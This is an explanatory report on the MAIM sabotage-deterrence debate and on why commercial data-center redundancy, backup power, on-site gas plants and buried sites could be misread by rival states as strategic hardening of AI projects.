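# Commercial data-center resilience mistaken for strategic hardening

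## Why protecting a data center could alarm a rival state

A data center houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies protect their data centers because outages cost money. They install spare machinery and backup generators, post guards, and keep copies of data at second sites. Since 2025, some strategists have argued that protecting certain data centers could also have military significance. They expect the leading states to keep one another from dominating AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and this threat would not restrain a project that sabotage could not stop. A rival state observing a well-protected site from outside would have to judge whether the owner was guarding against a power cut or preparing to withstand an attack, and it could judge wrongly.

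### Why a few data centers matter so much

Most data centers look like plain warehouses from the street. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* that more than ten thousand operate worldwide and that industrial-scale backup generators are typical equipment. Many are cloud sites, which serve a great many customers continuously and must rarely go down, because banks and payment platforms run on them. Owners build other sites mainly to train large AI models, and that training can restart from saved progress after an interruption. Some sites do both kinds of work, including two of the Yandex data centers that Ukrainian drones struck in Russia in October 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

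Training the most advanced models takes so much computing that it tends to be concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that the amount grows about fivefold a year. The chips have to exchange data constantly, so builders pack them close together. One standard rack, a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. A company can spread one training run over several sites to use spare power wherever it finds some, but every link between sites adds a point of failure, and every site needs its own permits. Writing before the first gigawatt-scale site had opened, Epoch AI guessed that training at a single site would remain the norm for two more years, but called this far from clear.

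In November 2026 the largest of the resulting sites was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing power capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The site capacities are outside estimates, which Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figures about 80% of the time. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. China's sites appear to be much smaller, based on the one that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* highlights. That site, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus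 2.

A government that wanted to stop a rival's most advanced training would therefore begin with a short list of sites. It could find them easily because their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Learning what the computers were doing would be harder, since one campus can serve many users and run many jobs at once, and outsiders often do not know for sure who is using it.

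### The threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, it could develop weapons its rivals could not match and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help, each generation designing the next. A lead of a few months could then widen until nobody could close it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics of the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja add that promises of good behavior would not help. An American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure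 Russia, and even allies would have reason to fear that the developer might lose control of it.

Sabotage deterrence is the expectation that rivals will disable the project of any state that races for AI dominance. In its best-known version, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to disable any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

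The actions they foresee escalate in steps. The first is espionage, by which a state learns how far its rival has come. Next is covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker spoils a training run. Then come open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, followed by physical strikes on the data centers themselves. These steps let a government show growing alarm, so the other side can back down before anyone fires a missile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites precedents for such sabotage in the US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. It also notes that bombing data centers would go far beyond anything in current relations between the United States and China.

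The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after a first strike. Under MAIM, the rival acts before the bid succeeds, and the penalty for making the bid is losing the project. Several critics, among them the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, find that penalty too light. A state that gives up its project ends up in much the same position as one whose project is wrecked, so they see little reason for it to give up. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful against a state determined to race, because it discourages the methods most likely to provoke an attack and forces the state to divert money from research to defenses.

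### Why the scheme needs vulnerable targets

Under that answer, a racer might still build the defenses, and if they worked, they would undo the arrangement. A rival's threat to disable a project deters its owner only while the project is easy to disable, so the threat would stop working if the project could withstand a cyberattack or a missile strike.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states reach understandings not to fortify their AI projects, with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a model. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles. Both accepted that they would remain exposed, because a country able to shoot down a retaliatory strike might feel free to strike first. Hendrycks and his coauthors also warn that even unconfirmed rumors of fortification can cause fear.

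Barnett and Scher cite the same treaty and ask what an equivalent would contain, such as an international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines. In their account, stability depends on how well each state can see the other's projects, how well it can sabotage them, and how long a state would need to advance secretly past the permitted level. Hardening makes sabotage more difficult, and a buried or closed site may also be harder to observe. Barnett and Scher also suggest that sabotage may become less effective over time, because each attack uses up a method and each side repairs the weakness it exposed. A state could therefore lose its ability to sabotage a rival even if the rival never fortified anything.

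During the Cold War, however, both superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and many strategists thought this made war less likely because neither side could hope to win by striking first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on that history to recommend making the American AI sector more resilient, both to deter conflict and to keep progress going in the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

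The disagreement is over whether protecting an AI project is like protecting missiles. Sheltered missiles could reassure both sides because they preserved a state's ability to answer an attack. On the MAIM view, a sheltered AI project preserves what the rival fears. A sector that is hard to knock out may still tempt fewer attackers, as the RAND paper argues. But American planners can count on that calming effect only if planners in Beijing reason the same way, and a government that accepts MAIM would not.

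Hardening a data center removes a rival's milder options, such as sabotage, before its harsher ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* prompted a wider literature on this point. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that where cyberattacks and sabotage are not feasible, or cannot do enough damage, a threatened state may see few other ways to ensure its survival. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly worry that countries with weak AI programs might prefer preventive war once they lose hope of disrupting a rival's work or stealing its models.

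### When protection counts as evidence of intent

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja argued that hardening could also help confirm a rival's belligerent intentions. If a rival hardens its project, dismisses demands for transparency and negotiation, and continues after other states have begun to escalate, they write, those states will have "ample confirmation" of such intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify the steps.

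The conditions attached to this claim make it narrower than the phrase suggests. Hardening alone is not enough; the rival must also have refused to talk and ignored warnings. But the argument still assumes that an observer can recognize hardening on sight, which commercial data centers make doubtful. According to Epoch AI, the plans for one of the data centers in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 diesel emergency generators. These are an ordinary form of backup power on an unusual scale, but an analyst who already suspected the worst could take them for preparations to outlast an attack on the grid.

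The other conditions are weaker safeguards than they look, because a private company might meet them innocently. It could refuse a foreign government's inspectors to protect its trade secrets and its customers' data. Warnings can also produce the evidence they are meant to test for. A company that has just suffered a cyberattack or a suspicious power failure will buy more protection whether or not it seeks dominance. The state that sent the warning would see this as a rival's refusal to back down.

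If a rival state treats protection as evidence of intent, mistaking commercial resilience for strategic hardening becomes dangerous. The degree of danger depends on how often the two look alike, and assessing that requires separate names for the kinds of protection.

Commercial resilience covers the features that keep a data center running through equipment failure, power loss, weather, accidents or crime. Owners buy them because outages cost money. Wartime protection shields a civilian data center against drones and missiles in an actual or expected war, whatever AI work it does. Strategic hardening is meant to let an AI project survive a rival state's sabotage or attack, so that the threat no longer deters the project.

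All three definitions depend on purpose, which satellite images cannot show, and the same generator could fit any of them. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the companies with the largest data centers have advanced cybersecurity and plans for natural disasters but did not design their sites with military threats in mind. Wartime protection is mostly a response to the attacks of 2026.

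Some protections don't fit neatly under any of these headings. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to guard AI models against the most capable state adversaries. Their equipment would include data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. An owner might want such a facility only to prevent theft, and a diode does not protect against missiles. But the facility would also shut out the spies and hackers on whom the lower rungs of the ladder depend. Barnett and Scher note that sabotage deterrence requires security that keeps models from terrorists and criminals but still lets rival governments look in and interfere. Companies seem unlikely to build to that specification.

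A government judging a site from outside can raise a false alarm by mistaking an ordinary site for a strategically hardened one, or it can miss a strategically hardened site by mistaking it for an ordinary one. Sites with wartime protection count as ordinary here, so mistaking their drone defenses for an attempt to escape deterrence would also be a false alarm. This distinction is adapted from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of MAIM that applies it to a rival's progress rather than its defenses. In one of the paper's examples, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. A false alarm could lead to needless sabotage and then retaliation, while a miss could leave a state relying on a threat that no longer works. A government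 that fears misses more will tolerate many false alarms.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept part of this. They want states to develop ways to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. That would help establish what a site is for, but it would not settle why its owner protected it.

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have attacked a data center because it mistook commercial resilience for strategic hardening. The attacks of 2026 had other motives, as far as outsiders can tell. Vogt and Kollars, in the Modern War Institute article, think Iran meant to punish American companies and their customers in the Gulf and to threaten further attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Ukraine's strikes as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Covert sabotage is less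 likely than missile and drone strikes to appear in the public record, because it might pass for an equipment fault. The record also covers a period when few governments had much reason to look for hardened AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja granted in September 2025 that building superintelligence was not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation, though they expected that to change.

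## Redundancy, backup power and guarding in commercial data centers

Cloud operators expect occasional grid and equipment failures, and they were buying protection against both long before anyone proposed deterring AI projects by sabotage. How much an owner buys depends mostly on what an hour offline would cost, so equipment that makes sense at a cloud site may be a waste at a training site.

### What happens when the grid fails

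A large campus takes its electricity from a high-voltage line. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the path from there to the computers. Transformers in an on-site substation lower the voltage, and smaller transformers next to the computer halls lower it again to a level the equipment can use. Each smaller transformer has its own generator, usually a diesel. Before reaching the computers, the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which consists of power electronics and a bank of batteries.

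When grid power fails, batteries take over in less than 10 milliseconds, so the computers keep running. The diesel generators need about 60 seconds to start and reach full power, and an automatic switch then moves the site onto them. The batteries typically last 5 to 10 minutes, which leaves time to try again if a generator fails to start the first time, as sometimes happens.

Cooling equipment has its own power path. In the basic layout that Ontiveros and colleagues describe, the batteries support only the computers, so when grid power fails, the cooling stops until the generators are running. Even a short stop matters more as racks get denser, because a rack that draws more than 100 kilowatts turns nearly all of that power into heat. Some operators therefore put pumps and fans on batteries too, or keep a tank of chilled water. Electrical faults happen more often than cooling failures, but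 a cooling failure usually takes down more of the site.

From then on, the fuel supply limits how long the site can run. Data centers commonly hold enough for 24 to 48 hours at full load. The *Data center tier comparison chart* from Flexential, which rents out data-center space, lists only 12 hours for a site with a single power path. Operators can extend the supply with tanker deliveries if the roads are open and the supplier has diesel.

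Backup generators take up a lot of room. A 3-megawatt generator has more than 4,000 horsepower, about as much as a locomotive, and the largest cloud companies often install 20 or more at a site. One of Meta's older building designs has up to 36, and Google's has up to 34. The engines can also run far longer than the fuel lasts. Owners buy them to earn an ordinary certificate under a widely used commercial standard. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) quotes the standard's requirement that generators at the better-protected sites "shall not have a limitation on consecutive hours of operation".

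### Spare units and the four Tiers

Engineers describe spare capacity relative to N, the number of units needed to carry the load. If a data center needs ten transformers, N+1 means buying eleven and 2N means buying twenty. With 2N power distribution, every rack has two feeds, an A side and a B side, and can run on either. The largest cloud companies often choose a cheaper design, such as four independent power systems of which any three can carry the site's load.

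Data centers sometimes keep their spare equipment running. Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a 150-megawatt campus that needs two large transformers and buys three. All three run at about two-thirds of capacity, because an unused transformer can deteriorate and the owner wants to find out early if a new one is faulty. Someone looking at the substation would see three working transformers and no obvious spare.

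The best-known scale for data-center resilience comes from the Uptime Institute, a company that has certified data centers since the 1990s. Uptime Institute (2021) describes four Tiers, each including everything in the one below. The table combines that description with the requirements that Siemens and Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* list.

| Tier | Equipment | Main power paths | What can still stop the computers |
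|---|---|---|---|
| I, Basic Capacity | N | One | Maintenance, or any failure of equipment or wiring |
| II, Redundant Capacity | N+1 | One | Maintenance, a wiring failure, some equipment failures |
| III, Concurrently Maintainable | N+1 | One active, one alternate | An unplanned equipment failure or an operator's mistake |
| IV, Fault Tolerant | N still available after any one failure | Two, both active | Several failures at once |

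Most data centers follow Tier III, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*. The reason an Uptime Institute executive gives there is maintenance, which has little to do with disasters. Equipment needs frequent work, and a second power path lets electricians switch off the part they are working on instead of risking their lives on live circuits.

Tier IV comes closest to what a military engineer might want. It requires continuous cooling and compartmentalization, which means putting the main system and its spare in separate spaces so that one fire or burst pipe cannot ruin both. Tier IV sites are less common, and their owners tend to be governments or firms that cannot tolerate an interruption. But the standard covers the failure of a machine or a cable, and a wall that holds back a fire for an hour or two may do little against a missile.

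A high Tier is also weak evidence that a site runs reliably. The Uptime Institute stopped attaching downtime figures to its Tiers in 2009 because downtime depends so much on how people operate the equipment. In 2021 it attributed more than 70% of all downtime to human error. Sales charts still include downtime or availability figures for Tiers; Flexential's lists 99.982% availability for Tier III. The Uptime Institute also warns owners against buying more than their business needs.

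### Why owners pay, and why they copy services to other sites

Cloud companies promise a level of availability in their service contracts, and customers can usually claim refunds when a company falls short. "Three nines" (99.9%) allows 8.8 hours of downtime a year, and "five nines" (99.999%) allows about five minutes. Lost business can cost far more than the refunds. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, puts the average cost of an outage in 2021 at $100,000. A five-hour failure of network devices in one Amazon region that year cost the company $34 million in revenue.

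Insurers and regulators also press operators to protect their data centers. An insurer that covers lost revenue has good reason to ask about tested generators and fire suppression. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires securities depositories to keep a second processing site far enough away that the same event will not disable both. According to Lee, China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016 required data centers to protect themselves against foreign as well as domestic threats. A Chinese operator that defends its network against foreign intruders may simply be obeying the law.

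No single building can reliably deliver five nines, so the promise usually covers a service that runs in several. Cloud companies group their data centers into availability zones, each with its own power and cooling. The customer's software runs in two or more zones. If one zone stops responding, a program that distributes the traffic sends requests only to the others, which is called failover. Users may not notice the failure if the remaining zones have enough spare capacity.

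Distance between sites makes the data harder to protect. To avoid losing any transactions, a bank can record each one at both sites before confirming it to the customer. A signal in optical fiber takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers and back, and one payment can involve many such exchanges, so the sites have to be fairly close together. They may then share a regional grid or a flood plain, or be exposed to the same war, as the attacks of 2026 showed. A copy on another continent avoids those dangers but usually lags behind, so the last few seconds of transactions may be lost when the main site fails. Large operators often keep both kinds of copy.

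### Guards, locks and insiders

Physical security works in layers too. A large site typically has a fence, cameras and a gate where guards check vehicles, and sometimes barriers to stop a truck from ramming the building. Inside, staff pass through doors that require a badge or fingerprint, and often a small double-door lobby that admits one person at a time. Customers who rent space may lock their racks in cages. Few employees can enter the computer halls, and the operator records who does.

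Fences and guards protect against people who want to steal equipment or data or do damage by hand. Lee lists physical access as one of six layers of security for an AI data center, because an intruder could carry off training data and a deceived employee could let an attacker in. The Telecommunications Industry Association's four-level rating for data centers covers physical security as well as power and cooling. Lee also finds that the industry has mostly treated AI sites like any other data center, with no security requirements of their own. If so, a fence and a guardhouse at an AI site are weak evidence that the owner did more than follow the usual rules.

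Commercial security weakens sabotage deterrence a little, whatever the owner intended, because background checks and locked halls also hinder foreign saboteurs. The mildest forms of sabotage that strategists envisage rely on an insider or a hacker, and the precautions a bank demands of its cloud provider target the same people.

### Why duplicates fail together

Adding a spare is very effective against independent failures. A power supply that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If a second supply is just as reliable, can carry the whole site alone, and fails independently of the first, both are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the time. This is about 32 seconds a year, a thousand times less than with one supply.

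Some events disable both supplies together. A flood can reach both sets of switchgear, or one bad delivery of diesel can clog every engine. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If 10% of each supply's downtime has a common cause, then both are down together for at least 0.1 × 0.001 of the year, or 52.6 minutes. Overlaps among the remaining, independent failures add about 26 seconds. The total is about 53 minutes a year, roughly a hundred times the result of the simple calculation.

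The table repeats the calculation for other shares and for a site with three supplies. It assumes that a common-cause failure disables every supply on the site.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Two supplies: yearly downtime | Three supplies: yearly downtime |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 1% | 5.8 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 10% | 53 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 100% | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |

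With a 10% share, a third supply prevents less than half a minute of downtime a year. Making the supplies less alike, for example by using a different fuel, or moving them apart, for example into a separate building, would help more.

An attack is a deliberate common cause of failure. An attacker who knows the layout can target whatever the main system and its backup have in common, such as the row where all the generators stand or the software that controls both power feeds. Redundancy designed for independent failures then protects much less, and in the worst case the site is no better off than if it had no backup.

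If a hacker only shuts down the local grid, the generators start as they would after a storm, and the site has a day or two of fuel. If a drone hits one generator out of twenty, an N+1 site may keep running. Commercial backup therefore gives real protection against an attack on the power supply, which is one of the milder steps in the MAIM scheme, but much less against a determined strike on the campus. It is hard to tell from the number of generators which of these threats an owner had in mind, because extra units add almost nothing against an attack that can reach them all.

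### Training sites that do without

A company training a large model regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model's state at that moment. After an interruption, it reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since. It would need checkpoints even if the power never failed, because parts fail often in a system with a hundred thousand chips.

A power cut wastes little time at a site that saves its progress often. If a site's grid connection is available 99.9% of the time and fails ten times in a year, the site loses 8.8 hours to the outages. If it saves its progress every hour, it also repeats about half an hour of work after each one. Including some time for restarting, it loses about 0.2% of the year. A second power system for a campus of several hundred megawatts would be expensive and would recover only that time.

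Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) introduces the company's Fairwater data center near Atlanta, part of a family of sites designed for AI. Microsoft chose the location for its reliable grid power and expects 99.99% availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, at the usual cost of 99.9%. It therefore leaves out on-site generation, the uninterruptible power supply and duplicate power feeds for the AI chips, which saves money and gets the site running sooner. Microsoft says this only about the AI chips at Atlanta, not about the storage and network equipment there or its other Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

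The Atlanta site does have energy storage, but Microsoft uses it to smooth out swings in the site's power draw. These swings occur during training because a huge number of chips calculate in step and then pause together to exchange data. A Google chart in SemiAnalysis' *AI training load fluctuations at gigawatt scale* shows swings of about 1.5 megawatts at a cloud data center and 15 at an AI one. Microsoft also reduces the swings with software that gives the chips extra work during lulls. S&P Global lists this smoothing among five commercial uses of batteries at data centers, along with reducing the need for diesel backup. A large battery yard at a training site may therefore do nothing to keep the computers running through a blackout.

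Other builders of AI sites are also accepting less backup. Li's *SemiAnalysis：美国电网容量2027年或转负*, a Chinese-language account of SemiAnalysis's research, reports that some very large AI data centers have given up the traditional five nines (99.999% availability) to open earlier. But this is not yet standard practice. The plans for one data center in Amazon's Project Rainier include traditional backup, with 238 diesel generators.

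One likely reason is that few large AI sites only train. Microsoft designed the Fairwater sites to serve customers as well, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, and although a training run can resume from a checkpoint after an outage, a customer's request can't. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that a gigawatt of computing can earn $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models. At that rate, an hour offline costs about $11 million, and 99.9% availability costs $90 million a year more than 99.99%. An owner who expects a training site to serve customers later therefore has a commercial reason to install generators now.

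Microsoft also connects its AI campuses through a dedicated fiber network so that they can share work. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* lists both resilience and extra capacity as purposes. Microsoft says its largest training jobs are outgrowing the space and power available at any one site. A rival might instead think the company dispersed the project so that no single strike could stop it.

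### Sites that build their own power plants

Some AI sites leave out generators, but others run on them all the time. The industry calls such power "behind the meter" because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Few companies were doing this when xAI brought in gas turbines for its Memphis campus in 2024. *Bypassing the Grid*, an early count by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, found 46 data centers with plans to generate their own power, which together made up about 30% of the data-center capacity planned in the United States.

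Owners of AI sites build their own power plants mainly to get power sooner. Cleanview found that a grid connection can take up to seven years. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) also describes utilities that promise several hundred megawatts for 2027 and later postpone to 2029 because transformers and circuit breakers are unavailable, often without paying a penalty. Building a plant costs more than connecting to the grid, but the owner of an AI site can afford it. A plant for a gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion, which Holbrook and colleagues compare with about 20 days of revenue.

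In March 2026, data centers worldwide had only 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power in operation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By November, the United States alone had 4.9 gigawatts operating and 15.8 under construction, and developers had announced more than 115, according to Cleanview figures in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Most of the announcements date from 2025 or later. Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) reported in October that the capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June.

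Other counts differ because they measure different things. Martos (2026), for the research group Global Energy Monitor, found 189 gigawatts of American gas projects intended for data centers, including plants whose developers only plan to serve them. Of that total, 16.9 gigawatts were under construction. Holbrook and colleagues count only binding equipment orders, which total 75 gigawatts. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), forecasts only 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030 and notes that most data center operators still prefer to use the grid. That range looks cautious, since nearly 21 gigawatts are already running or under construction in one country, though builders will not finish every project they have started.

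A site with no grid connection needs many spare generators because it has no other backup. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power takes 30% to 70% more capacity than the site uses. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin* describes the usual rule as one spare (N+1) or two (N+1+1), with the second covering a breakdown while another engine is under repair. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Together they provide over 2,100 megawatts of capacity for 1,400 megawatts of computing, and part of the difference runs the cooling.

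All this equipment can make a campus look much harder to disable than it is. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects whose owners expect only two or three nines of availability (99 to 99.9 percent) while running off-grid, or between 9 and 88 hours of downtime a year. Owners who later connect to the grid expect to gain another nine. By commercial standards, an off-grid campus is therefore less dependable than one connected to the grid. An attack on the public grid would not stop it, but it needs a steady flow of gas, and its power plant stands in the open. Some owners respond by adding a second pipeline, stored liquefied gas or engines that can burn two fuels. An analyst might take any of these as hardening against attack, but an owner would also buy them to guard against an ordinary fault such as a broken compressor.

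Many owners plan to operate off the grid only temporarily. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, found that Amazon is behind a campus planned for Pecos County, Texas, where 35 turbines could generate up to 7.65 gigawatts. The campus would start without a grid connection, but Amazon says it is designed to switch to grid service later. Once connected, owners often keep their generators as backup, as xAI has done at its first Memphis site. The training site then has both a grid connection and a private power plant. Someone who did not know its history could think it was built to keep running through an attack on the grid, when the owner simply did not want to wait for the utility.

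### What is normal at each kind of site

A cloud site normally has enough diesel generators to carry its whole load, a day or two of fuel, duplicate power feeds, guards and a second site ready to take over. Their absence would be more surprising than their presence. At a training site on a reliable grid, the owner can leave out much of the backup power, as a leading company has done at the Atlanta site. A full set of generators at a training site would need explaining, though plans to serve customers would usually explain it. At a campus without a grid connection, it is normal to have a gas plant with 50% more capacity than the load and a large bank of batteries to steady the power.

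These norms are also changing quickly. On-site gas plants went from rare to common in about two years, so an analyst who compares a new campus with the data centers of 2023 will find almost everything about it unusual. A campus's workload can change even faster. A company that switches a campus from training to serving customers may order a hundred generators that year, and a rival that still lists it as a training site could mistake the order for hardening.

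## Commercial sites that are buried, submerged, remote or secretive

Some commercial data centers resemble military shelters much more closely than a campus with extra generators does. Companies have put computers in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and steel capsules on the seabed. They also build far from cities, divide work among distant campuses and keep their names out of planning documents. They do all of this for ordinary business reasons, but some of it would also help in an attack. Rock can stop a missile, and a company that divides its work loses less when an attack disables one campus. But a seabed capsule is in some ways easier to sabotage than a building, and remoteness and secrecy offer little protection from a government with satellites and spies.

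The buried and submerged sites are also small. The table compares some of them, and one remote site above ground, with the largest AI site, the 1,037-megawatt campus at New Carlisle. The shares are approximate because some of the figures may include cooling while others cover only the computers.

| Site | Setting | Power | Share of New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natick, Scotland (2018–2020) | Capsule on the seabed | 0.24 MW | 0.02% |
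| HiCloud, Shanghai | Partly submerged, beside a wind farm | 2.3 MW | 0.2% |
| Intacture, Italy | Working dolomite mine | 5 MW | 0.5% |
| Iron Mountain, Pennsylvania | Former limestone mine | 15.5 MW | 1.5% |
| Lefdal, Norway | Former olivine mine | 37 MW | 3.6% |
| Narvik, Norway | Remote, above ground | 92 MW (projected for late 2026) | 8.9% |

### Mines, caves and bunkers

Companies began renting out computer space in old bunkers in the mid-1990s. DCD's *From the mushroom cloud to cloud computing* (2025), by the anthropologist A.R.E. Taylor, traces the trend to bombings in London, New York and Oklahoma City, which made city centers seem unsafe for data centers. The attacks of September 2001 destroyed several data centers in lower Manhattan, and more firms then moved their systems out of town, some underground. Taylor writes in an article carried by NZCity that former bomb shelters in China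 and Soviet command centers in Kyiv now store data. The customers mostly fear losing their records. Storing records takes little electricity compared with training AI, which probably helps explain why the sites have stayed small.

Most underground data-center projects occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters because underground construction is expensive, according to Miller's *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (2026). TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* describes converting an old mine or bunker as much cheaper and faster than building a new data center above ground. That is unlikely to be true of every bunker, but a dry mine with large chambers saves the owner the cost of a building.

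A mine can also make cooling cheaper. The records-storage company Iron Mountain runs a data center 220 feet (67 meters) down in a former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania. According to the US Department of Energy's *Iron Mountain Data Centers*, the company chose that part of the mine because it stays cool all year and has an underground lake that can carry away heat. Iron Mountain's *W. Pennsylvania data center (WPA-1)* gives the capacity as 15.5 megawatts, while Bisnow, a property news site, puts the potential capacity at 40 megawatts. Bisnow also sees the growing number of floods and severe storms as a reason for certain customers to go underground.

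The data center in western Norway's Lefdal mine is larger. It uses one of the mine's six levels and has 37 megawatts in operation and another 43 under construction, according to 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that agreed in 2026 to buy a majority stake. The mine already had 120,000 square meters of usable chambers, according to Business Norway's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter*. DCD's *Data mining* (2025) describes computers 700 meters inside a mountain, cooled by water from a deep fjord and powered by cheap electricity from nearby hydropower and wind farms. Being out of sight also helps the business. An executive told DCD that no local resident had ever complained about the data center.

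Lefdal also expects some AI racks to weigh 35,000 pounds (16 metric tons) or more within a few years, so it is planning wider doors and stronger floors. An outsider might mistake the stronger floors for protection against bombs. The company also plans to add two more levels, which would add 320 megawatts and bring the total to 400. A commercial mine could then hold a sizable AI training cluster, and a rival could no longer rely on small size to distinguish such mines from the projects it fears.

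Some of Lefdal's protection is deliberate. When the company added 60 megawatts of power capacity, it put the transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain. Its marketing chief said the main reason was to keep out people and "drones/other unfriendly activity," as Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* reports. Transformers usually stand outdoors, so putting them inside removes a weak point. The motive was still commercial, since Lefdal rents out space and advertises itself as one of the most secure data centers in the Nordic countries.

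Operators often market such sites as protected. Intacture, a 5-megawatt data center about 100 meters deep in the Italian Alps, was designed to share a working mine with stores of apples, wine and cheese, according to Chapman's *A Look at the World’s First Data Center in an Active Mine* (2024). Its builders excavated and reused 63,000 cubic meters of rock, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Intacture has opened a data centre beneath a mountain* reports. 9colonne's *Italy’s first underground mine data center opens in Trentino* describes the remaining rock as a shield against all dangers, including hostile drones.

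Taylor observes that Cold War bunkers were meant to stay secret, while companies publicize theirs. Bahnhof, a Swedish internet provider, fitted out a 1943 civil-defense bunker under Stockholm with waterfalls and backup engines from German submarines. *Future‐proof*, Taylor's study of how such sites are marketed, describes how operators promote the bunkers as storage that will withstand whatever the future brings. This publicity makes commercial bunkers easy to find. Operators also have a reason to exaggerate how much the bunkers can withstand, and a foreign analyst might believe them.

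Fear of war can be a commercial motive. In *Corporations dig deeper* (2025), Jones reported that large companies, especially cryptocurrency firms, were shopping for bunkers that could protect their data centers and executives from a nuclear blast. A company can want such protection without taking part in any race for AI dominance.

To protect its own data, the Chinese company Tencent built a data center inside a 100-meter-high hill in the southwestern province of Guizhou, with more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels that are partly natural caves. The design reportedly meets the highest standards of civil air defense, and the metal gates should survive most disasters and attacks, according to DCD's *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, called it the safest data center in China and said it would hold the company's most vital data. Deng's *Tencent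 builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* reports that this includes data from the messaging service WeChat. The hill also supplies enough cold air to cool the computers for about 70% of the year.

The data center has room for 300,000 servers, but only one-sixth of them would be in the tunnels, according to Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). At an assumed 500 watts each, those 50,000 servers would draw about 25 megawatts. Xinhua also describes the site as indistinguishable from natural caves at a distance. An analyst who knew about the gates and the greenery, but not about the other 250,000 servers, could easily mistake an expensive archive for a hidden AI project.

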